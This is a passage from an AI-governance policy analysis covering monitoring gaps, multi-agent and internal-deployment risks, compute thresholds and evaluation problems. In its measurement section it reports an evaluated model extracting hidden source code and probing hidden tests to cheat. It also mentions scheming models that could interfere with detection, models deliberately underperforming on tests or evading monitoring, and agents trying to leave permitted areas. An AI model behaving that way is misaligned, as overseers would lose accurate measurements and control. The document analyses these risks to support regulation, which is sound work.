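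Governments sometimes require monitoring without defining what would count as a problem. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines a memorandum from the White House budget office on how federal agencies buy AI. The memorandum requires ongoing monitoring and recommends test data that resemble actual use, but it doesn't give a baseline for detecting changed conditions or a threshold at which the supplier must retrain the system.

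A contract that requires "monitoring" but specifies neither the baseline error rate nor the number of cases to check lets the supplier dismiss almost any result. Suppose a system that reads medical scans has a 5% error rate when a hospital buys it, and a later check finds 8%. If the hospital checked 100 scans, chance alone would usually produce a rate between about 1% and 9%, so the increase might be due to chance. If it checked 1,000 scans, the usual range would be about 3.6% to 6.4%, and 8% would be a clear warning.

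*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) uses real incidents to test the EU's AI Act, its data protection law and a voluntary American standard, and notes that researchers have rarely checked whether harm from an AI system triggers a specific legal obligation. The same method could test the apparent gap in finance by checking which existing rules covered known AI failures at banks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that 11 of the 20 jurisdictions have bodies that evaluate AI, but that their laws attach almost no consequences to what those bodies find.

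The most useful studies would need data that companies hold. When a company adds a feature such as long-term memory to a chatbot, it could give the feature to a random half of users a month early. Outside researchers could then compare how much time the two groups spend with the chatbot and how often they show signs of distress.

Strauss and colleagues propose three levels of access to such data. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records by subpoena. Companies that shared data would get some protection from lawsuits, much as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. Strauss and colleagues expect minimal overhead for companies, which already collect the data. That seems optimistic. Removing private details from millions of conversations is difficult, and by their own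 account companies keep the logs secret partly because the contents could be used against them in court.

Researchers paid more attention to monitoring in 2026, when the studies of medicine, defence and incident law discussed above all appeared. But the year's best-known incidents were sudden break-ins with identifiable victims. A gradual rise in emotional dependence on chatbots has no specific date, so it would probably not trigger the incident-reporting duties that legislators have been writing.

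### Interactions among many AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages or buying goods. When many agents interact, they may collude, spread one another's errors or compete for resources, even if each one behaves well alone. Only nine federal documents mention such risks, and Strauss and colleagues found research on agents "notably absent" from the companies' safety work up to March 2025. But technical specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues consistently ranked research on interactions among agents highly.

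Analysts don't know how well a test of one agent predicts the behaviour of a group. Suppose a test finds that an agent tries to leave its permitted area in one run out of 1,000. If 700 such agents work independently, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. The harm may be small if the other 699 ignore the attempt, but if they copy it, a failure that looked rare in testing spreads through the whole group. Researchers could measure this by running groups of different sizes, with and without a way for the agents to communicate, and comparing how often a failure spreads.

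The legal questions are just as open. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds a general lack of rules on delegation, consent, authentication and revocability. If a traveller's AI agent hires a second agent to book a hotel and the traveller then cancels the trip, it is unclear whether cancelling the first agent's authority also cancels the second's, how the hotel could tell, and who pays if the booking goes ahead. Lawyers could start with the law of agency, which has long dealt with human representatives who exceed their instructions. But it assumes the representative can be sued, and an AI agent has no assets or legal personality of its own.

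The Hugging Face break-in, which involved about 700 agents, has made it much harder to dismiss the subject as speculative. But all of those agents belonged to one developer, which could stop them and read their logs. In a failure among agents from several companies, no single company would own them all, and the break-in offers little guidance on who would have to act first. The federal count ends six months before the break-in, so repeating the count could show whether legislators responded. A response may take time, since some of the laws in the count took over a year to pass, and one took 664 days.

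### AI used inside companies before release

Developers usually use their most advanced models internally before anyone outside the company can. Staff may give such a model weaker safeguards than the public version and access to the company's code and computers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observed that governance of this internal use "appears absent". One danger it examines is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. A scheming model with access to the company's research could interfere with the systems meant to detect it.

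*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that governments and the public lack basic information about how companies use AI internally. Customers and journalists can find faults in a released product, and the company often responds by fixing them, but nobody outside the company sees the faults of an internal system. By contrast, American drug companies must submit detailed trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

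The comparison with drugs supports telling a regulator about a product before it is on sale. It is less useful for working out the details, because a drug trial has a clear start and tests a fixed substance, while an AI developer may change a model every week and let staff use each version the same day. Requiring a new filing for every version would give an agency more filings than it could read. It might be better to require notification based on the access a model receives. For example, a company could be required to notify the regulator when it first allows a model to change its own training code, or to act on the internet without a person approving each step.

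Analysts designing such a rule would need to know how often companies grant these kinds of access and with what safeguards. They could start with a confidential survey of developers or the risk summaries that California's SB 53 already requires. They would also need to read existing laws closely, because some may cover more than officials assume. *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use. Whether a law covers an unreleased model may therefore depend on one definition, which a legislature could amend to settle the matter.

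The events of 2026 probably drew more attention to this question than to the other four. An internal model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and European officials have since had to consider whether their law's exemption for research covers it. But most of the attention is on security tests that went wrong. Companies also use unreleased models for ordinary work such as writing software, where a harmful change could go unnoticed for longer than an attack on another company.

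### A coordinated response when safeguards fail

Most AI safety policies are designed to prevent harm. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that they neglect how organisations would act together if prevention fails. A policy may specify when the company will stop releasing a model, but cloud providers, power companies and government agencies can rarely learn from it what the company would do in a crisis or what it would need from them. Mengesha bases this on a reading of the literature, not a count of policies, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

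A standard problem in economics explains the gap. Suppose ten companies could each pay $10 million towards a shared response team, and each payment would prevent $30 million of losses, spread evenly among the ten. A company's own payment would save it only $3 million, so it would lose $7 million by paying. But if all ten paid, each would spend $10 million and avoid $30 million in losses. Every company would be better off with the team, but each would prefer the others to fund it.

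Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avert an imaginary climate disaster. When the players didn't know exactly how much was enough, contributions fell sharply, although everyone would have preferred to cooperate. AI developers are in a similar position, because they disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and can't predict how their competitors would respond to a warning.

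Other fields have partial solutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries can use the same terms during an emergency. International health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within fixed times. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the operators of each kind of critical infrastructure. These arrangements developed over decades, often after disasters, and there may be less time to learn with AI. AI incidents are also harder to classify, since a cyberattack on a laboratory could cause a biological emergency.

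Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would describe possible crises and ask developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies to file plans. Each organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would then do, and what money or staff it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps.

For example, the authority might ask what would happen if a company found unknown AI agents in its systems. The company might plan to wait for the developer to shut them down, while the developer might plan to wait until the company had proved where the agents came from. Each plan could look sensible alone, and only a comparison would show that nobody would act.

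Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail. Organisations might file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, and a full registry could give officials false confidence. Companies might also persuade the authority to leave out awkward scenarios. One remedy in the proposal is a bond that an organisation would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Somebody would still have to decide, perhaps during a crisis, whether the trigger had been met, and companies would have a reason to write vague triggers.

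Mengesha argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later. That is true only if the imperfect system improves the response, which analysts could test cheaply before any government builds the system. They could run the same tabletop exercise with 20 groups, let half of the groups read one another's plans beforehand, and compare how quickly each half contains the simulated attack.

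The break-ins of 2026 have led governments to work on incident reporting. Officials who receive a report would still need an agreement on who cuts off the agents' computing power, who warns other possible victims and who pays for the work.

### Economic and distributional effects

The gap between expert concern and coverage in federal documents is widest for economic harms. The Delphi panel ranked the concentration of power fourth of 24 risks by severity, yet only 21 federal documents mention it and one covers it well. Thirty-six mention inequality and declining job quality, and seven of those cover them well. Hung and colleagues suggest that officials avoid these subjects because they involve value judgments about who should get what, which are hard to agree on.

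The exclusion of general laws matters especially here, because governments mostly deal with economic harm through taxes, unemployment insurance, labour law and competition law, few of which need to mention AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* calls oversight of AI's use of energy and water "notably absent", but a data centre must obey general environmental law like any other large building. An analyst would have to ask whether these general laws would still work if AI changed the economy quickly. Unemployment insurance, for instance, is designed for an economy in which most people who lose a job find a similar one within months.

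Officials would need to know which workers will lose income, how long the losses will last and whether the gains will go mainly to customers, employees or the owners of AI companies, but much of this is still uncertain. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can hide who gains and who loses, because it compares only total gains with total losses. Suppose a policy that speeds up the use of AI brings $10 billion a year to people who earn $200,000 on average and costs workers who earn $50,000 a total of $4 billion. The policy would pass a cost-benefit test because its benefits exceed its costs by $6 billion.

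If people gain the same satisfaction from every doubling of their income, as in one version of Jones's model, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone with a quarter of the income. The workers' $4 billion loss then counts as $16 billion, which exceeds the $10 billion gain to others by $6 billion, so the policy fails. This understates the harm if the losses fall on a few people who lose most of their income. But the government could tax $5 billion of the gains and pay it to the workers, which would leave both the workers and those who gained better off. An analyst should therefore compare the policy with and without compensation before advising against it, and check whether the government can practically identify the people who lost out.

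An if-then rule could help when nobody knows how large the job losses from AI will be. A legislature might agree in advance to extend wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people forced into lower-paid jobs, if employment in the occupations most exposed to AI falls by a set amount compared with similar occupations. Such a rule would require regular data on how employers use AI and a way to separate the effect of AI from that of an ordinary recession.

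The break-ins of 2026 offer no evidence on any of this. Job losses and concentrated ownership build up over years, so no single event is likely to force a decision about them the way an attack on a company can. The distribution of gains between countries is covered even less in a count of American documents, because the count leaves out foreign law by design. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* notes that countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have little part in writing AI standards, although decisions about those standards will affect what their people can use and what protection they get.

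## How a technical finding becomes a legal threshold: training compute

A law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers in terms that a developer's lawyers can check. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly based this definition on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The idea came from researchers who had found that models improve with more training compute.

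### From a scaling law to a trigger

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how wrong its predictions are. Researchers found that loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law. In simplified form,

loss = *a* / compute*ᵇ*,

where *a* and *b* are constants estimated from experiments. If *b* were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11%, whether the developer started with a small training run or a large one.

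Legislators care about danger, which scaling laws don't measure, so policy analysts have argued for a connection between the two. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that lower loss tends to make models more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm because people can misuse them in worse ways and will rely on them more. They admit that each link is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. For example, if the correlation at each of the three links (compute to loss, loss to ability, ability to risk) were 0.8, with independent errors, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8³).

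Heim and Koessler defend compute as a legal threshold mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate it before training begins, while there is still time to secure the model against theft. A cloud provider can check the estimate from how long its chips ran, without seeing the model's design. Using less compute to avoid the law would normally produce a worse model. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold spares small companies and universities. They estimate that, at optimistic prices, renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶.

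*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also singled out compute as a good way to regulate the most compute-intensive models, but warned that progress in hardware and software would make many such rules less effective over time.

Engineers estimate the compute for a language model with a short formula:

C = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to learn from its mistake. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

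6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

This model's training compute is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and below the threshold of 10²⁶ in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a week, so 10,000 of them would need at least 19 weeks to train the model. A cloud provider would notice a customer using that many chips.

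### The numbers in the law

Heim and Koessler attribute the tenfold gap between the two thresholds to their different purposes. The American order was meant to cover future models, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above its threshold of 10²⁶. The European threshold already covered a handful of existing models.

Hooker (2024) writes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that nobody gave a reason for the exact numbers. She headed the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer, at the time, and the company drew on her essay for a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*. Hooker quotes a computer scientist who thought the order's figures had huge "signaling power". Later events support him, since California and New York both adopted 10²⁶ after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

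| Law | Compute line | Company test | What follows from crossing the line | How the line can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Developer notifies the government and reports security measures and test results | Secretary of Commerce updates it |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | European Commission amends it |
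| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in revenue the year before, for the full duties | All covered developers publish basic facts and report incidents; large ones also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks | Legislature amends the law, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Similar duties, plus a disclosure statement that large developers must file | Legislature amends the law, with yearly advice from a state office from 2028 |

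The company tests came from political bargaining as well as analysis. A California Assembly committee first added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups. Lawmakers later raised it to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025). They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered, so California needs a new statute to change its threshold, while the European Commission can amend its own.

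New York's law originally used a different test. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered models above 10²⁶ operations if the compute cost more than $100 million, and some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output. The amended text published by the New York State Senate uses California's definition and drops the cost condition and the provision for smaller models.

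A revenue test is simple to apply but can miss a well-funded newcomer. A startup with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train a model using 10²⁷ operations and not face the full duties in either state until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

### What weakened the proxy

Legislators chose training compute for the legal threshold when developers improved their models mainly through larger training runs. Since then, developers have found more ways to improve a model without a larger training run.

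One way is to let the model compute for longer when it answers. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so the 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it first works through a problem in 100,000 tokens, it needs about 8 × 10¹⁶. Training the model took as much computation as writing 450 million answers of that length, but the computation used for answers does not count towards the threshold.

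*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold could match one above it by using more computation per answer. Counting the extra computation wouldn't neatly solve the problem, because the total depends on how each customer uses the model, which a regulator can't know in advance. The method has limits, since a GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation per answer.

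Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Even a fivefold gain would make the example model perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. They still recommended counting only the main run, because later training usually added about 1% to the total and downstream companies repeat it many times. California and New York count later training too, which now looks like the safer choice. If a developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations on the main run and 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, the total would cross the states' threshold but the main run alone wouldn't.

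Distillation is a second way around the threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses its output to train a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable. Suppose the student has 30 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens, of which the example model generated 1 trillion. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and generating those 1 trillion tokens takes another 0.8 × 10²⁴. A recital to the EU Act says that computation used to make synthetic training data should count, but the total is still about a quarter of the EU's threshold.

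Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that EU officials can also classify a model by its capabilities, using benchmarks and other indicators. California and New York have no such alternative. New York's original clause on distilled models applied only if the compute cost more than $5 million, so it would not have covered this student model, which would cost under $2 million at Heim and Koessler's prices.

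Better algorithms reduce the compute everyone needs to reach a given result. If efficiency triples every year, a result that took 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later (10²⁶ / 3²). Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* gives a slower estimate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. At that rate, the same result would take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, still well below the American threshold.

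As training runs grow, more models exceed fixed compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Many will come from the same few companies, but regulators would still have far more models to oversee than the handful that exceeded the EU's threshold in 2024.

Regulators therefore have reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions, as Heim and Koessler explain. If training efficiency triples each year, a threshold set at 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years to keep covering the same level of ability. To keep covering only the largest training runs, which have grown about fourfold a year, it would have to rise to 1.6 × 10²⁷. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 140, and no technical finding can settle which to use. The EU Act defines high-impact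 capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler take to mean that its threshold should follow the frontier. But a threshold that follows the frontier eventually stops covering models that once justified the rule, even if society is no better defended against them.

Training compute may not reliably identify the most capable models. In the GPT-4 era, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds partly because the leading language models had consistently used the most compute. Epoch AI later found that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker OpenAI model. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. One reversal doesn't mean that compute has stopped mattering, but Heim and Koessler had expected any break in the relationship between compute and capability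 to be gradual.

### Whether a crude filter is good enough

Hooker's main objection is that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given amount of compute. Scaling laws predict loss, and she notes that researchers often base them on fewer than 100 models. Skill at writing code has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Legislators therefore can't use a scaling law to determine whether the risk of biological weapons begins at 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ operations.

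The revoked order's threshold for biological models supports her argument. One protein model used six times that much training compute without seeming much more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

Her evidence that small models often beat large ones is less direct. She shows that the best score on a public leaderboard among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. But a model with a tenth of the parameters of a larger one and ten times the training data uses the same compute, so comparing models by size can exaggerate how badly compute predicts performance.

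Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should serve only as an "initial filter". Models above it would get official attention and closer testing, and the required safeguards would depend on the test results. They compare this threshold with the one in the EU's law on online platforms, where reaching 45 million monthly users triggers a duty to assess risks. The AI Act works similarly, because a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can still try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

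Casper and colleagues accept a crude threshold for process rules, such as a duty to register a model, because a mistake means only a little unnecessary paperwork for some company. They think compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

This defence works better for harmless models above the line than for dangerous models below it. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and the filter selects 20 models, including eight of the ten. Twelve harmless models get extra scrutiny, which may be a small burden. The two dangerous models that the filter misses get no extra scrutiny, however light the duties are. The EU can reduce this problem by designating models below its line. SB 53 doesn't cover models below its own line, although according to its findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025),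 models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically, such as one covering the top 5–10% of each year's models on an index of several measures. This would make the regulator's workload more predictable. But it would select the same share of models however many were dangerous, and a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would rank high enough to be covered.

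### Capability and company triggers

In California, that uncertainty would count against Hooker's proposal. The state's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the Department of Technology must consider when it reviews the state's definitions, including whether developers can apply a definition before training, how simple it is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler used similar tests a year before the law passed. The table applies these tests, and two more from Heim and Koessler, to the main alternatives.

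| Trigger | Known before training? | Simple to apply? | Can outsiders check it? | How closely does it follow danger? | Does it spare small developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Mostly | Yes, through cloud providers | Loosely, and less than before | Usually, until compute gets cheaper |
| Tested capabilities | No | No | With difficulty | Most closely | Only while dangerous abilities are expensive to build |
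| Company revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, if accounts are audited | Weakly | Yes |

A capability trigger is tied directly to the danger, but it takes effect too late to govern how a developer trains the model or protects it from theft during training. Heim and Koessler also warn that companies could choose favourable tests, and that a model might deliberately do badly on them. Capability tests work better as a second stage after a compute filter, provided they are reliable enough to support legal duties.

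A compromise is "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would count as having used about 10²⁶. But regulators would first have to agree on how to measure the gains, and developers would have to reveal more about their methods. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now.

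A company trigger suits duties that concern the whole organisation, such as protecting whistleblowers or securing its computers. It can also cover models that the company uses only internally. A revenue threshold alone would also cover large retailers and banks that build no frontier models, so California and New York combine it with a compute threshold.

Even the combination leaves it unclear how the law applies to companies that adapt someone else's model. SB 53 counts computing for "the original training run" as well as later changes, but it is unclear whether a company must count a run that another developer carried out. According to an analysis in Lawfare, counting that run could technically make Airbnb a frontier developer for adapting Qwen, a Chinese model, for customer service. Excluding it could let companies such as Cursor, which makes programming tools, offer near-frontier models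 with little oversight. The analysis suggests counting all the computation behind a model but narrowing the definition of a frontier developer.

The department collected public comments until June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Changing the 10²⁶ threshold wouldn't deal with distillation or longer computation at the time of use. California could instead keep the threshold as a first filter and let an agency designate a model below it when tests or incidents reveal a serious danger. The state would then miss fewer dangers, but a developer might learn only after training that its model is covered.

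## Technical gaps that keep safety findings from supporting rules

Legislators rely on training compute partly because tests of dangerous abilities aren't yet reliable enough to base a legal duty on. Making them reliable is one task of technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". A researcher in this field might, for example, build a way for an inspector to check whether a safety researcher has made a model behave better.

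In their account, such work serves three purposes. It can identify where a government needs to act, as when someone who tracks progress in AI video warns of convincing fakes before they become common. It can inform a choice between options, because technical details may decide whether a duty to register works better than a duty to disclose. It can also enhance the options by making a new rule enforceable. If auditors could test a model reliably without seeing its inner workings, a legislature could require audits without making companies reveal their most valuable property.

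Reuel and colleagues arrange the open problems in a grid. The rows are six capacities needed to govern AI, and the columns are four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. Two of the capacities apply to all four targets at once.

| Capacity | What it means | Example of an open problem | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding out what an AI system can do and what effects it has | Testing how a group of AI agents behaves | Models and algorithms |
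| Access | Letting outsiders study a system and its data | Studying users' conversations without learning who the users are | Deployment |
| Verification | Checking a specific claim | Confirming that a model learned from the dataset its developer names | Data |
| Security | Keeping out thieves and saboteurs | Building chips that resist tampering | Compute |
| Operationalization | Turning goals into requirements | Deciding what an engineer must do to satisfy a law that demands "adversarial testing" | All |
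| Ecosystem monitoring | Tracking how people develop and use AI | Mapping the supply chain behind AI systems | All |

Progress on one problem can make another worse. Wider access to a model gives thieves more ways to steal it, and chips that report large training runs could also let a government spy on their legitimate users. Reuel and colleagues take no position on which tools governments should adopt and describe many of the tools as speculative.

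### Measurement

METR's time horizon is a measure that might seem to suit a law, because it is a single number that rises as models improve. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Researchers give a model many tasks of different lengths and fit a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)*ᵇ*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

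In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts.

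| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tasks measure reliably |

An invented example shows how scoring can change the result. A model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, which suggests a horizon shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If the testers leave out the tasks where it cheated, the rate is 50% and the horizon is about 16 hours.

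METR considers none of its three figures robust. A law that imposed duties at 40 hours would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard method but cover it under the other two. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful testers might get different figures even if they agreed on the scoring.

This is a problem of internal validity, which concerns whether a result reflects the model or the way someone tested it. Reuel and colleagues also discuss construct validity, which is whether a test captures the concept it is meant to measure, and ecological validity, which is whether its results carry over to real use. The virology test lacked ecological validity as a guide to what novices could do in a laboratory. Researchers can check an evaluation by building a small model with a known fault and seeing whether the evaluation detects it, though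 this may not work for faults that appear only in the most capable models.

Even a valid test can miss dangerous behaviour. Reuel and colleagues calculate that GPT-2, a model from 2019, could receive about 10⁹⁴ different inputs of 20 tokens, more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe, so testers can only try a sample. If a model does nothing harmful in *n* independent tests, testers can be 95% confident only that its rate of harm is below roughly 3 / *n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the model might still do harm in 0.3% of uses, or 30,000 times a day if people use it ten million times a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean tests, all resembling real use.

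A legal threshold needs a result that a second competent tester could reproduce, and a scoring method that lawmakers choose before any developer knows which method would favour it. An analyst can help by matching the scoring method to the rule's purpose. If the rule concerns how much engineering work AI can take over, cheating should count as failure, because an employer wouldn't get working software from it. If the rule concerns computer break-ins, cheating is relevant evidence, because getting at hidden code takes some of the same skills. A rule could also require closer examination of any model with conflicting results. METR did something similar informally. It used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models and didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement.

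OpenAI has since proposed a different measure. Its leaders want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology outlet. The limits would be based on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and is closely related to the loss in scaling laws. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

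OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies, partly because developers cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a probability of 1 in 2³⁹⁰⁰. If one developer cuts the passage into 1,300 tokens, the perplexity is 2^(3900/1300) = 8. If the other cuts it into 1,000 tokens, the perplexity is 2^3.9, or about 15. An analyst could propose measuring uncertainty per character instead, on passages that an outside body keeps secret. That would still miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki concedes perplexity does. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify them.

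### Access

Many tests also require access that only the developer can grant. An outsider with "black-box" access can send a model questions and read the answers. "White-box" access includes the model's weights and internal calculations. Reuel and colleagues want researchers to work out which audits are possible at each level in between, and how much each level would help someone steal or misuse the model.

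METR had more access than an ordinary customer when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided a "railfree" version as well as the final model, let METR read the model's unedited reasoning, and updated its answers to a risk questionnaire. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says both sides understood this review as a check for trade secrets, and that it changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR adds that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they may have learned to evade monitoring. It says outsiders could check this only with deep access to a developer's internal systems.

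In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised the same. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled how to pay these evaluators, how much they may see or whom they will report to. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its policy on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it was finalising contracts with outside assessors at the time. Evaluators depend on employees who can tell them what to look for, and whoever is right, the dispute may discourage others from talking to them.

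A legal right of access has to specify exactly what the evaluator may see. An analyst can work this out by starting from the question the rule is meant to help answer.

| Question | Access an evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Does the public version refuse dangerous requests? | The same access as a customer |
| What could the model do if someone removed its safeguards? | A version without safeguards |
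| Did the model see the test questions during training? | The training data, or a way to search it |
| Did staff act on warning signs? | Internal records and interviews |
| Is the model harming its users? | Conversation logs, with identities removed |

The rule also has to specify who controls the evaluator's report. It could let the developer remove trade secrets from the public version while a regulator receives the full text. Developers often update models without notice, so outsiders cannot repeat an earlier test. The rule might therefore require developers to keep each tested version available for a set time.

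Technical tools could make developers less reluctant to give outsiders access to their models and data. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that can run a program while hiding its contents even from the machine's owner. An evaluator could use one to test a model without seeing its weights, and the developer might not need to see the test questions. Reuel and colleagues found early work on such methods but no established practice. For conversation logs, they point to OpenSAFELY, a British platform where academics analyse patients' health records where they are stored, without seeing the raw data. The platform also shows the public how researchers use it.

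### Verification

In verification, an outsider tries to confirm or refute a claim about a model, such as "this model was not trained on these medical records". This differs from using access to the model to discover what data it was trained on. A regulator often needs to verify such claims without learning the developer's secrets.

One basic claim to verify is that the public uses the same model the auditor tested. A developer could run the audited and public versions in trusted execution environments that issue a certificate for the exact system inside. The auditor would file the certificate in a public registry, and a user's software could check that every answer came with a matching certificate. Any change to the system would break the match, which is a weakness because developers change their systems more often than auditors can examine them. If a developer updates its model every week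 and an audit takes a month, the public version will almost never match. Engineers can detect a change, but an analyst or a lawyer has to decide which changes are large enough to require a new audit.

A second method, the zero-knowledge proof, shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A developer could use one to prove that a model reached a certain test score without sharing the weights. Reuel and colleagues note that these proofs require a lot of computing, which so far limits their use on large models.

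Laws sometimes require a check that nobody can perform. The EU's AI Act calls for ways to detect AI-generated media, but Reuel and colleagues judged that the tools available at the time couldn't provide them. Watermarks, which are hidden signals that software can detect, survive better in images and audio than in text. People can also remove the written labels that some companies attach to files.

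An agreement between countries would be even harder to verify, because each government would suspect the other of hiding something and neither would want to open its data centres completely. If two countries agreed to limit what developers may train, a developer could save a coded fingerprint of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the training. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the training on computers that both sides trust and check whether the fingerprints match.

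If the record has 1,000 sections, ten are false and the inspectors rerun 100 at random, each false section has a 90% chance of escaping. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

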